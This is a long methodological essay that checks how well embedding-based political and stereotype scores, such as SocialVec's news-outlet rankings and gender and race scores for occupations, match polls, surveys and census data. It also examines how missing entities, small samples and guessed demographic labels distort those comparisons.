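| | SocialVec | Wikipedia2Vec | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, 2014 poll | 0.82 (31) | 0.36 (28) | −0.40 (23) |
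| Rank correlation, 2019 poll | 0.85 (30) | 0.28 (28) | −0.32 (23) |
| Correct side, 2014 poll | 94% | 55% | 32% |
| Correct side, 2019 poll | 97% | 60% | 27% |
| Correct side, 2014 poll, 22 outlets in all three sets | 95% | 55% | 27% |
| Correct side, 2019 poll, 22 outlets in all three sets | 95% | 50% | 23% |

Their reason for comparing ranks is based on the confusion between Pearson and rank correlation described earlier, but there are better reasons to do it. A difference between two cosine similarities and a position on a nine-point index are in different units, and there is no reason to expect a linear relationship between them. Using ranks also stops a few extreme outlets, such as the Limbaugh and Hannity radio shows, from dominating the result. However, many outlets have similar audiences, so part of their order is due to chance. For example, 37% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans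 had used ABC News in 2019, and the figures for CBS News were 33% and 26%.

A Spearman correlation of 0.85 across 30 outlets means that the squared differences in rank add up to about 674, or 22.5 per outlet. The square root of 22.5 is 4.7, so a typical outlet was about five places from its position in the poll, compared with about twelve if the order were random. With Wikipedia2Vec, a typical outlet was about ten places from its position in the 2019 poll, not much better than the eleven or so expected from a random order of 28 outlets.

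A high correlation can come mostly from telling the two parties apart, as it did with Barberá's scores for members of Congress. Pew's figures allow a rough check on whether that happened here. Six of the 30 outlets in the 2019 poll were more popular with Republicans than with Democrats. If a method ranks those six furthest right, as the poll does, its overall rank correlation is

0.48 + 0.51*ρ*₂₄ + 0.01*ρ*₆

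where *ρ*₂₄ is the rank correlation among the other 24 outlets and *ρ*₆ is the rank correlation among the six. A method that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered each of them at random would therefore average only 0.48. To reach 0.85, it would also need a correlation of about 0.7 among the 24. So SocialVec probably did more than separate Fox News and its allies from everyone else. It also seems to have picked up differences within the larger group, which runs from outlets with mixed audiences, such as ABC News, to ones with very liberal audiences, such as Vox.

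The correlations of 0.82 and 0.85 are not independent, because twenty outlets were in both of Pew's surveys and Lotan and Minkov used the same embeddings and the same two anchors each time. The 2019 index takes account of party, so we might expect scores anchored on two party leaders to match it better. The correlation is slightly higher, but the difference is too small, and the lists of outlets too different, to draw any conclusion from it.

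Lotan and Minkov conclude from the weak results for Wikipedia2Vec and Wikidata that embeddings learned from factual sources fail to reflect political affinity. Their second experiment suggests a milder conclusion, since their classifier for Twitter users' party reached an AUC of 0.69 with the Wikidata embeddings and 0.60 with Wikipedia2Vec, compared with 0.80 for SocialVec. The Wikidata embeddings therefore held some information useful for predicting party, although subtracting one president's similarity from another's did not reveal it. Some of that information may have come through race, which the same embeddings predicted with an AUC of 0.86.

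### Left or right: is 97% a good score?

The "correct side" figures come from a simpler test that uses only the sign of each score. Lotan and Minkov report one error for each poll. This matches the 2019 figure, since 29 correct out of 30 is 97%. But the published 2014 figure of 94% corresponds to two errors among 31 outlets (29 out of 31 is 93.5%), while one error would give 97%. Either the text or the table must be wrong, but only by one outlet.

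The percentages for the other two sets of embeddings also need to be read carefully, because they make sense only if outlets without an embedding were counted as errors. Wikipedia2Vec's 60% on the 2019 poll must be 18 out of 30, since no number of correct answers out of the 28 outlets it has embeddings for rounds to 60%. It was right for 18 of those 28, or 64%. The rows for the 22 outlets in all three sets don't have this problem.

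An important baseline is how often someone would be right without looking at any data, by guessing "Democratic" for every outlet. For the 2019 poll, Jurkowitz and colleagues give the share of each party that had got political news from each outlet in the past week. That share was higher among Democrats for 23 of the 30 outlets, so the guess would be right 77% of the time. It was higher among Republicans for Fox News, Breitbart, the Daily Caller, the Washington Examiner and the radio shows of Limbaugh and Sean Hannity. The New York Post tied at 5% each, and counting it as Democratic would raise the baseline to 80%.

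The 2014 report shows the positions in a chart. It doesn't give the number of outlets on each side, only that more were to the left of the average respondent than to the right, but we can estimate the split. Pew Research Center found eight outlets that consistent conservatives trusted more than they distrusted. One was the Wall Street Journal, whose audience was close to the average. If the other seven were the only ones with right-leaning audiences, and all seven were among Lotan and Minkov's 31, always guessing "Democratic" would again score 77%.

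SocialVec's 97% therefore means it classified five or six more outlets correctly than always guessing "Democratic" would. The improvement is real, but smaller than a comparison with a coin toss would suggest. It would be fairer to calculate accuracy separately for each party's outlets and average the two. If the New York Post counts as Democratic, always guessing "Democratic" is right for all 24 Democratic outlets and none of the six Republican ones, so its average is 50%. SocialVec's average would be 92% if its one error was a Republican outlet, or 98% if it was a Democratic one.

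Luck is not a plausible explanation for this. If the outlet SocialVec mislabelled was Republican, then all five of its Republican labels were correct. Someone who picked five of the 30 outlets at random would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of picking only Republican ones. If the mislabelled outlet was Democratic, the chance of doing as well at random is even smaller.

By contrast, Wikipedia2Vec and Wikidata both did worse than the constant guess. On the 2019 poll, Wikidata's accuracy was close to the 20% it would have got by calling every outlet Republican. This may be because nearly all the outlets were more similar to Trump than to Obama in those embeddings. In that case, moving the zero point would greatly improve the accuracy without changing the ranking, so the rank correlations are the better test of what the embeddings contain.

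The two-way test also assigns a side to outlets that don't clearly belong on either. Pew itself used three groups in a study that sorted people by their news habits (Pew Research Center, 2021). It called an audience left-leaning if its share of liberal Democrats was at least two-thirds higher than its share of conservative Republicans, right-leaning if the reverse was true, and mixed otherwise. In 2019, 32% of liberal Democrats and 26% of conservative Republicans had got news from ABC. If the two groups were equally large, ABC's audience would have 23% more liberal Democrats than conservative Republicans, so it would count as mixed.

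For outlets like this, the correct answer in a two-way test depends on whether the dividing line is the middle of Pew's scale or the position of the average American. Lotan and Minkov don't specify which they used.

### Scores based on what outlets publish

Researchers can also learn scores from the articles themselves. In *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms* (2022), David Rozado and Musa al-Gharbi trained separate embeddings on each outlet's articles and measured how close political terms were to positive and negative words. If "conservative" is closer to positive words than "liberal" is, that suggests the outlet leans right. Their scores had a correlation above 0.7 with human ratings of the outlets' bias.

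In *Machine-Learning Media Bias* (2021), D'Alonzo and Tegmark placed newspapers on a map based on how often they used different phrases, without first labelling any newspaper as left or right. Two newspapers that both write "undocumented immigrants" where others write "illegal immigrants" would tend to end up near each other. One direction on the map matched the usual left–right classification well, and D'Alonzo and Tegmark interpreted the other as a newspaper's attitude towards the establishment.

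The higher figure for follow lists (0.85, against 0.7 for text) does not show that they work better than text, because the studies covered different outlets and used different measures of agreement. More importantly, Lotan and Minkov were trying to match the politics of audiences, whereas the target in the text-based studies was judgements about content.

Those judgements often come from media-rating organisations such as AllSides, which gives each outlet one of five labels from "Left" to "Right". It relies partly on blind surveys, like those of the Wall Street Journal mentioned earlier, and partly on reviews by panels with members from the left, centre and right. Hiding the outlet's name in the surveys is sensible, because people who know they are reading Fox News may rate its reputation instead of the article. The panels are meant to stop one side's idea of the centre from deciding the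 label, but the label is still a judgement, and people in another country or decade might put the centre elsewhere.

Ratings may not be purely about content, either. AllSides summarises Pew's 2014 audience study on its website. If a rating draws partly on audience data, it is not an independent measure of content, and its agreement with a follower-based score would be less impressive. Researchers who use ratings as reference data should check what evidence each label is based on.

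Audience and content scores often agree, because many people prefer news that fits their views, but they can also differ without either being wrong. In 2019, 22% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans had got political news from the BBC in the past week, so a good audience score should place it on the Democratic side. A content score could still place it near the centre. Republicans were slightly more likely to trust the BBC (21%) than to distrust it (16%). Similarly, Democrats were twice as likely as Republicans to use PBS, the American public broadcaster, but more Republicans trusted it than distrusted it.

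An outlet can attract one party's supporters for reasons other than its political slant. Language is an obvious reason for Univision, and interest in foreign news might be one for the BBC. A content score that puts such an outlet in the centre could therefore still be right, even if it doesn't match Pew's poll results.

### How current are these results?

Lotan and Minkov downloaded their follow lists in early 2020, a few months after Pew's second poll, so that comparison is well timed. The 2014 poll was about six years old by then. According to Jurkowitz and colleagues, the share of Republicans who distrusted CNN rose from 33% in 2014 to 58% in 2019, and the share who distrusted the Washington Post rose from 22% to 39%. Changes this large could have altered who used these outlets, although distrusting an outlet isn't the same as avoiding it.

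The scores are best read as a description of outlets' followers in early 2020. Pew's 2025 survey of 30 news sources offers a newer ranking of audiences, but if an outlet's position in that ranking differed from its position in the old embeddings, we couldn't tell whether its score had been wrong from the start or its audience had changed since. Repeating the comparison properly would require follow lists from around 2025.

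## How closely do scores for kinds of people match surveys and employment statistics?

Researchers also use embeddings to score kinds of people, such as nurses, teenagers or criminals. They derive these scores from text instead of follow lists, and check them against employment statistics or surveys of what people associate with each group. Scores for gender often match the outside data well, but scores for race sometimes hardly match them.

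### Checks against employment statistics

Caliskan and colleagues mainly compared embeddings learned from web text with results from the Implicit Association Test. They called the link between gender and careers "veridical", meaning that it reflects how men and women are distributed across jobs, and distinguished it from associations about race or gender that they considered problematic.

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) compared gender scores for occupations with the percentage of women in each US occupation in 2015. They used embeddings learned from Google News articles, and averaged the embeddings of male words such as "he" and, separately, those of female words. An occupation's score is its distance from the male average minus its distance from the female average, so a positive score means that the occupation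 is closer to the female average. For ethnic groups, they used common surnames in place of gendered words.

Garg and colleagues report their results as *r*², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. Its square root is the size of the Pearson correlation, which the last column of this table gives:

| Scores | Reference data | *r*² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and occupations | Share of women, 2015 | 0.499 | 0.71 |
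| Hispanic people and occupations | Census, 2010 | 0.279 | 0.53 |
| Asian people and occupations | Census, 2010 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| Women and occupations | Ratings of stereotypes | 0.655 | 0.81 |
| Chinese people and personality traits | Student surveys, 1933–1969 | 0.146 | 0.38 |

Later papers have confused the correlations with *r*². The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* gives the first correlation as 0.50, and Joseph and Morgan quote correlations of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity, which appear to be the last two values of *r*². The actual correlations are considerably higher.

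Garg and colleagues left Black Americans out of the table because Black and white Americans share too many surnames for the method to tell the two groups apart.

They also tested embeddings learned from books and other texts of each decade from 1910 to 1990. In every decade, the scores correlated with the share of women, but less strongly than in Google News, with coefficients as low as 0.35. A single line fitted to all the decades did nearly as well as a model with an adjustment for each decade (*r*² of 0.236 and 0.298). A given score therefore corresponded to very roughly the same share of women in any decade.

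In these historical embeddings, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the male words. A shift like this doesn't show up in a correlation, but it means the sign of a score doesn't always show which sex was the majority in an occupation.

The average score across all occupations followed the average share of women much more closely. It moved towards the female side between the 1950s and the 1990s, as more women took up these jobs. Averaging cancels out many of the errors for individual occupations, so the evidence is better for the broad trend than for any single job. Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into the ranking of individual words.

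### Facts or beliefs?

Two jobs might both have a 60% female workforce, while people think of only one as a typical job for a woman. To test whether the embeddings reflect the workforce or such beliefs, Garg and colleagues used ratings of occupational stereotypes from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Across the same occupations, the embedding scores had a correlation of 0.81 with these ratings and 0.67 with the share of women in each occupation.

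They then used the share of women in each occupation to predict its embedding score and, separately, its stereotype rating. The two sets of residuals, the parts that the predictions missed, had a correlation of 0.81. When the embeddings linked a job with women more strongly than the workforce would suggest, people usually did so too. If the embeddings reflected only the workforce, their residuals would be noise, unrelated to those of the ratings.

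Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues tested this more directly in their 2017 preprint of the same title by putting both measures into one model of the embedding scores. The stereotype ratings remained a strong predictor, but the share of women was no longer statistically significant.

Employment may still influence the scores, since stereotypes partly follow employment. The comparison also had two sources of error that would weaken the match with the workforce even if the news articles described it accurately. Garg and colleagues had to match census categories to single words by hand, and the articles came from a range of years, while the employment figures came from one.

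An embedding score can match people's current associations even when these differ from the historical facts. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, found that both their survey respondents and the Google News embeddings placed techno music towards the white end of a racial scale, although Black artists in Detroit played a large part in creating it in the 1980s.

Surveys record the beliefs people are willing to state, whereas the Implicit Association Test measures how quickly they pair words. According to *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, Kurdi and others scored 20 social groups for warmth and competence. A well-known theory of stereotypes predicts that the two are unrelated, or that groups seen as warmer tend to be seen as less competent. In both the embeddings and the implicit tests, groups that scored higher on warmth also tended to score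 higher on competence. So a score can match one measure of people's attitudes but conflict with a theory based on another.

### A survey of cultural associations

Kozlowski and colleagues carried out their own survey, in which 398 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States rated 59 items from 0 to 100 on three scales: feminine to masculine, white to African American, and working class to upper class. The items included occupations, foods, clothes, vehicles, sports, kinds of music and first names. In the published version, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) compared the average ratings with scores from three sets of embeddings, and found these Pearson correlations:

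| Source of the text | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Books, 2000–2012 (Google Ngrams) | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Scores for gender matched the outside data well in every set of texts, but the match for race depended heavily on the text. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that technical books may contain few racial associations. They had also converted the books to lower case, which left fewer pairs of anchor words for race and meant that "black" and "white" would often refer to colours.

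Anchor words may have affected the results for class too. In the preprint, the correlation for class in the web pages was only 0.40. For the published version, the researchers used the same survey but chose new pairs of opposites from five thesauruses, which probably explains most of the improvement.

Many of the 59 items behind the correlation of 0.75 for race were not people, so it does not by itself show how closely scores for people match the survey. The preprint gives separate results for each topic, using a slightly different measure. This is the share of pairs that the Google News embeddings put in the same order as respondents did, where guessing would score 50%. It includes only pairs that respondents rated clearly differently, such as steak and salad on the gender scale.

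| | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 95.2% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Music | 73.7% | 100% | 94.4% |
| Clothes | 72.7% | 92.5% | 51.8% |
| Occupations | 91.7% | 53.2% | 36.1% |

For race, the embeddings got every pair of first names right, but the researchers had picked names especially typical of Black or white Americans. The embeddings got only 36.1% of occupation pairs right, which is worse than guessing. The survey included only eleven occupations, and 36.1% must mean 13 correct pairs out of 36, so the low score could be due to chance. Still, the result gives no reason to trust a racial score for an occupation, even from the embeddings that did best on race overall.

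### Joseph and Morgan's wider test

A poor match could come from the embeddings, the anchor words, the formula or the subject. Joseph and Morgan varied all four to try to separate these causes.

Each of the 247 people in their survey answered questions about only four of the 57 labels, which included "toddler" and "bully", so about 15 people rated each one. The answers gave seventeen scales:

- three for general impressions: bad to good, weak to powerful, and inactive to active
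- one each for age and gender
- five for the percentage of people with the label who are white, Hispanic, Asian, Middle Eastern or Black
- seven for how strongly the label brings to mind family, politics, justice, medicine, business, education or religion.

Joseph and Morgan then computed scores from twelve public sets of embeddings. They took anchor words from the survey questions, a thesaurus and earlier studies, and used several published scoring formulas. They repeated the analysis with three older surveys, which covered gender stereotypes of occupations, personality traits and general impressions.

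Across all these combinations, the average correlation between the scores and the surveys was 0.32. A careful researcher would avoid some of these combinations, so embeddings can match the surveys more closely than this. But someone who picks a method without being able to test it could end up with one of the poor combinations.

The correlation depended most on the scale. It was highest on average for associations with institutions such as politics and medicine, and much higher for gender than for race or age. The choice of embeddings could lower it by as much as 0.35, but nine of the twelve sets gave the best result for at least one scale. The formula made little difference. The anchor words usually didn't either, but using the survey's own wording for gender instead of "he" and "she" lowered the correlation by about 0.5.

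Joseph and Morgan conclude that what researchers measure matters more than how they measure it. Their results support this, but Kozlowski and colleagues' results for race show that the choice of training text can also make a large difference. With the same items and survey answers, the correlation was 0.75 for embeddings trained on news articles and 0.27 for those trained on books.

### Why gender did well and race badly

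Embeddings recovered beliefs about gender much better than beliefs about race, even though people notice both almost automatically. Joseph and Morgan attribute this to the labels differing much more on gender. They found a correlation of 0.91 between how widely the labels' average ratings were spread on a scale and how well the embeddings did on that scale, after allowing for the choice of embeddings, anchor words and formula.

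A narrow spread lowers a correlation even if the scores are just as accurate. In this invented example, the scores for five labels are wrong by the same amounts on two scales:

| Label | Error | Wide scale: survey | Wide scale: score | Narrow scale: survey | Narrow scale: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | 10 | 20 | 46 | 56 |
| B | −10 | 30 | 20 | 48 | 38 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
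| D | −10 | 70 | 60 | 52 | 42 |
| E | +10 | 90 | 100 | 54 | 64 |
| Correlation | | | 0.95 | | 0.30 |

On the wide scale, errors of 10 points are small compared with the differences between labels. On the narrow scale, they are larger than any of those differences. Because the errors here are unrelated to the survey values, the correlation is

*r* = √(*S*/(*S* + *E*))

where *S* is the variance of the survey values and *E* is the variance of the errors. When *S* falls from 800 to 8 and *E* stays at 80, *r* falls from 0.95 to 0.30.

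Errors in the survey make this worse. In Kozlowski and colleagues' survey, individual answers typically differed from an item's average by 20 points or more. If Joseph and Morgan's respondents disagreed as much, an average of 15 answers would have a standard error of about 5 points. An error of that size hardly matters when labels are 80 points apart, but it could hide their real order when they are close together.

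The choice of labels helps explain why the spread was so different. Joseph and Morgan did not ask about the gender of labels such as "man" and "woman", or the race of labels such as "Asian" and "Hispanic", because the questions would have been confusing. They did ask about the gender of "mother", "father", "sister" and "brother", which fall at the two ends of the gender scale, but they had no comparable labels for race. Even "criminal", the label respondents associated most with Black people, had an average estimate of only 47.3% Black.

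Joseph and Morgan accept that a list of labels that differed a lot by race and little by gender might reverse the result and put race ahead. So their findings don't show that embeddings contain little information about race. Kozlowski and colleagues chose items that they expected to differ widely on their scales, which probably raised their correlations.

The choice of items can also hide a bias. Joseph and Morgan tested embeddings that other researchers had altered to remove gender bias. The correlation between the scores and people's beliefs about gender was only 0.05 for the occupations those researchers had used, but 0.4 for Joseph and Morgan's own labels, so a good deal of the bias remained.

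Researchers can guard against these problems by reporting the spread of the survey ratings with each correlation. They can also plot the scores against the ratings and report how far the scores typically fall from the best-fitting line. In the example, that distance is the same for both scales, which shows that the measurement is no worse on the narrow one.

### Extreme beliefs and middling ones

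A correlation describes a whole set of labels, but users often want to know about one of them. Joseph and Morgan therefore also tested individual beliefs, such as how old people think a "boy" is. They took all the labels that respondents rated as clearly older or younger than "boy" and counted how many the embeddings placed on the correct side of "boy". On average, 74.9% were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures for the three older surveys were between 71% and 82%.

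These percentages are somewhat inflated because, for each scale, Joseph and Morgan used whichever combination of embeddings, anchor words and formula gave the highest correlation with the survey. Someone without a survey would not know which combination to use.

The embeddings were almost always right about labels at the far ends of a scale, but much less reliable near the middle. This is partly because labels in the middle usually have more close neighbours, and labels with similar scores are easier to put in the wrong order. If each label's score has a typical error of 10 points, two labels that are really 60 points apart will almost never come out in the wrong order, but two that are 10 points apart will do so about a quarter of the time.

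Beliefs at the ends of a scale are also the most widely shared. A label can only have an average rating near 100 if nearly everyone rates it near 100. An average of 50 might mean that everyone chose the middle, or that half the respondents chose 10 and the other half 90. In the second case, the texts probably contain conflicting associations too, and it isn't clear what the right score would be.

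Distance from the middle was the only factor that predicted accuracy in all four surveys. Together with how common a word is, how many meanings it has and how much respondents disagreed, it explained only about a third of the variation in Joseph and Morgan's own data. For instance, the embeddings placed "thug" and "criminal" perfectly on the scale for Black people but did badly on "liberal", and Joseph and Morgan could not explain why.

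This makes it risky to score a group that nobody has surveyed. Joseph and Morgan suggest that it may be safest to study only the most extreme scores. But when labels hardly differ, the highest and lowest scores mostly reflect error rather than extreme beliefs. On the narrow scale in the example, label A has the second-highest score although its survey rating is the lowest of the five.

An extreme score is more convincing if similar groups are known to differ widely on the same scale. A researcher scoring an unsurveyed occupation for gender could point to many successful checks on other occupations. For race, it would be sensible to survey at least a few similar occupations first. Historians usually can't run new surveys for the periods they study, so Garg and colleagues relied on the few old ones that exist. Their scores for Chinese people matched students' stereotypes only weakly (correlation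 0.38), although changes in the scores between 1933 and 1969 matched changes in the stereotypes better (0.69).

### Who answered the surveys

These studies mostly measure the beliefs of American internet workers and students. Kozlowski and colleagues' respondents were 34 years old on average, and about half had at least a bachelor's degree. In the census data used for comparison, the average age was 47 and 31% had a degree at that level. Only 26 respondents (6.5%) were African American. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups but did not adjust for age, and weighting can't make 26 people represent the full range of Black Americans' views.

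Kozlowski and colleagues argue that flaws in their survey sample could only weaken its match with the embeddings, so their correlations are conservative. This is true of random errors, but not necessarily of a skewed sample. If the respondents resemble the people who write news articles, for example in education, they may share associations that the wider public does not. The embeddings would then match this sample better than they would match the country as a whole.

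Joseph and Morgan deliberately did not record their respondents' age, sex or race, because they assumed that people within a national culture mostly agree about what labels for kinds of people mean. For most labels, their averages for general impressions were close to those from an earlier survey, which gives the assumption some support. But Joseph and Morgan acknowledge many exceptions. Members of a group could easily differ from everyone else in their beliefs about which groups are criminal or powerful, and a single average would hide that.

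### Newer embeddings and other languages

Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, tested whether newer kinds of embeddings do better. They collected more than 500,000 articles from 47 left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning US news outlets and measured the outlets' bias about gender, ethnicity and religion. They used psychological research on how prejudice differs between liberals and conservatives to predict which outlets should show more bias, because they had no survey ratings for comparison.

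The results from word2vec did not fit these predictions well. The researchers also tried BERT, a language model that gives a word a different embedding in each sentence, and averaged each word's embeddings into one. This and the other newer methods came closer to the predictions but did not fully match them. The predictions are weak reference data because they come from research on individuals, and a conservative newspaper need not express the same prejudices as conservative voters. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the predictions rather than the embeddings.

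*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (2023) applied WEAT to embeddings from Wikipedia in 82 languages and from web pages in 75. It measured how strongly men are associated with careers, mathematics and science, and women with family and the arts, in each language's embeddings, and found stronger stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. The word lists were mostly translated from English, and a translated word may not have the same associations as the original. To find out whether gender scores are as accurate in these languages as in English, researchers would need to ask speakers of each language to rate the same words.

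## How do missing entities and small samples affect the comparison?

Researchers can compare a bias score with a poll only for entities that have both. Pew asked about 36 news outlets in its 2014 poll, and Lotan and Minkov matched 31 of them to Twitter accounts. SocialVec had embeddings for all 31, Wikipedia2Vec for 28 and Wikidata for 23. Coverage, the share of entities in the reference data that have an embedding, was therefore 86%, 78% and 64%.

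The 86% figure understates SocialVec's coverage. Pew gave no position to four of the 36 outlets, so no method could have ranked more than 32. SocialVec also covered every outlet in the 2019 poll.

### Why missing outlets matter

The three sets of embeddings were tested on different lists of outlets, and some lists are easier to rank than others. In this invented example, Method P has embeddings for eight outlets and Method Q for six of them. The numbers are ranks from left to right.

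| Outlet | Poll | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 6 | missing |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 3 | missing |
| G | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| H | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Rank correlation, all available outlets | | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Rank correlation, six shared outlets | | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Method Q seems better only because it doesn't rank C and F, the two outlets that Method P ranks incorrectly. Method P's correlation rises from 0.79 to 1.00 when only the six outlets that both methods rank are counted.

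Missing outlets can also lower a correlation. If Method P had no scores for A and H, the outlets at the two ends that are easy to place, its correlation would fall from 0.79 to 0.49.

The remedy is to compare methods on the outlets they have in common. Lotan and Minkov did this for 22 outlets, but they reported only how many outlets each method put on the correct side, not the rank correlations. The percentages given earlier mean that SocialVec placed 21 of the 22 correctly on each poll. Wikipedia2Vec placed 12 correctly on the 2014 poll and 11 on the 2019 poll, and Wikidata placed 6 and 5, respectively.

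SocialVec's lead on this test is therefore not due to coverage, and it is unlikely to be luck. On the 2014 poll, SocialVec got at least nine outlets right that Wikipedia2Vec got wrong, and the reverse happened for at most one. If the two were equally good, a split as uneven as ten to one would occur about once in 85 tries. Rank correlations for the same 22 outlets would be more informative, since they don't depend on the zero point.

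The percentages for the full lists are harder to interpret because they include outlets without an embedding. Wikidata's 27% on the 2019 poll means 8 out of 30. But Wikidata was right for only five of the shared outlets and had an embedding for one other, so it can have been right for at most six. At least two outlets with no Wikidata embedding must have been counted as correct, perhaps because the program gave them a default label. For the same reason, Wikipedia2Vec can have been right for at most 17 of its 28 outlets on that poll, although its published 60% implies 18.

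### Obscure entities are missing most often

Entities are not missing at random, which makes the gaps more harmful. Lotan and Minkov looked for all 201,247 of their entities in Wikidata and Wikipedia and found about 16%. More than half of the 10,000 most followed entities were in Wikidata, compared with 5% of the 10,000 least followed.

A comparison on shared entities therefore covers mostly famous ones. It is fair to both methods, but it doesn't show how well either would work on local newspapers or small charities.

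Coverage also depends on which entities the researcher counts. Only about one in six of all entities has an entry in Wikidata or Wikipedia, but about half of those that the average user follows have one (116 out of 228), because people mostly follow famous accounts.

SocialVec has a cut-off of 350 followers, so only about 0.2% of the 90.4 million accounts that the sampled users followed have embeddings. Lotan and Minkov add that some kinds of entity, such as places, may be poorly represented on Twitter, and that the platform can ban accounts. Twitter suspended Trump's account, the Republican anchor, in January 2021, so follow lists collected that spring would have given no embedding for it.

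### A larger test of coverage

Thirty outlets are too few to show much about the effect of coverage. Lotan and Minkov's experiment on predicting Twitter users' traits, described earlier, is more useful. It covered about 3,500 users, with 80% used to train the classifier and the rest to test it.

The median user followed 104 entities with a SocialVec embedding, 27 with a Wikipedia2Vec one and 19 with a Wikidata one. Only 4% of users had fewer than ten SocialVec embeddings, compared with 23% for Wikipedia2Vec and 33% for Wikidata. The classifier uses the average of a user's embeddings, which is a noisy summary of their interests when there are only a few.

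Lotan and Minkov tested a restricted version of SocialVec to find out how much of its lead came from having more embeddings. They left out entities that the Wikipedia-based sets lacked, which reduced the median number of entities per user to 25.

The table gives the ROC AUC for each trait. Guessing would score 0.5. For age, the two groups are users over 25 and younger users.

| | SocialVec | SocialVec, shared entities | Wikidata | Wikipedia2Vec |
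|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median embeddings per user | 104 | 25 | 19 | 27 |
| Age | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.686 | 0.614 |
| Children | 0.683 | 0.665 | 0.614 | 0.610 |
| Education | 0.739 | 0.698 | 0.690 | 0.628 |
| Ethnicity | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.864 | 0.704 |
| Gender | 0.890 | 0.859 | 0.803 | 0.641 |
| Income | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.682 | 0.635 |
| Party | 0.798 | 0.748 | 0.694 | 0.599 |

For age, the AUC fell from 0.738 with all the embeddings to 0.705 with only the shared ones. This means that out of 100 pairs of one older and one younger user, the classifier would put about 70 in the right order instead of about 74.

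The restricted version still outperformed both Wikipedia2Vec and Wikidata on all seven traits. On average, it kept about 80% of SocialVec's lead over Wikipedia2Vec but only about 55% of its lead over Wikidata. So nearly half of the lead over Wikidata seems to have come from coverage.

Even the restricted comparison may favour SocialVec, since its restricted version had a median of 25 embeddings per user and Wikidata had 19. Some of the remaining gaps are also very small. With about 700 users in the test group, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the 0.008 lead on education could easily be due to chance.

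Coverage does not fully explain the results, because Wikidata beat Wikipedia2Vec on all seven traits with fewer embeddings per user. Restricting SocialVec removed mostly less famous accounts, so it changed the mix of accounts as well as their number. Following a local band or a hobby club may reveal more about someone than following a film star. Removing the same number of accounts at random would show the effect of quantity alone.

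### The trait labels were guesses

The age and ethnicity labels for these users came from Mechanical Turk workers, not from the users themselves. For *Inferring Latent User Properties from Texts Published in Social Media*, Volkova, Bachrach and colleagues (2015) asked the workers to glance through 5,000 Twitter profiles and judge each user's traits. An AUC of 0.953 for ethnicity therefore measures agreement with the workers' impressions. Volkova and Bachrach (2016) call the traits "perceived" in a later paper, *Inferring Perceived Demographics from User Emotional Tone and User-Environment Emotional Contrast*.

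*Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) tested how accurate such guesses are. The researchers showed workers 20 tweets from each user and collected nine guesses per user. The users had stated their gender or age elsewhere. The majority guess was right about gender for 85.8% of users. The average guess of age had a correlation of 0.63 with true age, and workers tended to underestimate older users' ages. Volkova and colleagues' workers could see whole profiles, so they may have done better.

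More guesses would not remove errors that most people share. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (2014) reports that more than 10% of Twitter users write in a way that players of an online guessing game did not associate with their sex.

A classifier trained on guesses can learn the guessers' mistakes. Volkova and Bachrach's gender classifier matched 84% of the workers' labels, but only 58% of the labels in another dataset, which took users' gender from their linked blogs. Part of that drop may be because the other dataset was harder, since even a classifier trained on it got only 71% right. Flekova and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Their classifier correctly classified 83.4% of users when trained on guesses and 85.3% when trained on users' own statements.

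Lotan and Minkov's users also had several years to change. Someone whom a worker judged to be 22 in 2015 would have been 27 by October 2020, but still had the label "25 or under". Only 3,558 of the 5,000 accounts were still active by then, and the people who had left Twitter may have differed from those who stayed.

### Why a good average doesn't justify judging one person

Volkova and Bachrach argue that such predictions can be useful for studying groups even when they are unreliable for individuals. Predictions of party can be unreliable for individuals even at an AUC of 0.80, which is consistent with a classifier that labels 72% of each party's supporters correctly. Lotan and Minkov's labelled users were 76% Democrats. In a group of 1,000 with that share, the classifier would label about 173 of the 240 Republicans and 213 of the 760 Democrats as Republican, so more than half of the people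 labelled Republican would be Democrats.

The raw total for the group would also be wrong, at 38.6% Republican instead of 24%, but a researcher who knows the error rates can correct it. If the classifier labels 72% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats as Republican, the true share is (0.386 − 0.28)/(0.72 − 0.28), which is 24%. The correction cannot show which of the 386 people labelled Republican are Democrats.

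### Outlets with few followers

An outlet's score can be unreliable because few people in the sample followed it. Lotan and Minkov found that the outlets they had put on the wrong side were the ones with the fewest sampled followers in each poll. If popularity had nothing to do with errors, the one outlet they misclassified in the 2019 poll would have had a 1 in 30 chance of being the least followed. A connection is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

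In the preprint, Lotan and Minkov also report no errors among outlets with at least 5,000 sampled followers. They report this cut-off after examining the errors. When the only errors are the least followed outlets, some cut-off will always exclude them and leave perfect accuracy. To test the figure of 5,000, they would need to apply it to outlets they had not yet scored.

A minimum of 5,000 sampled followers would probably also exclude more than 90% of the 201,247 entities, because only about 5,500 of them had 10,000 or more.

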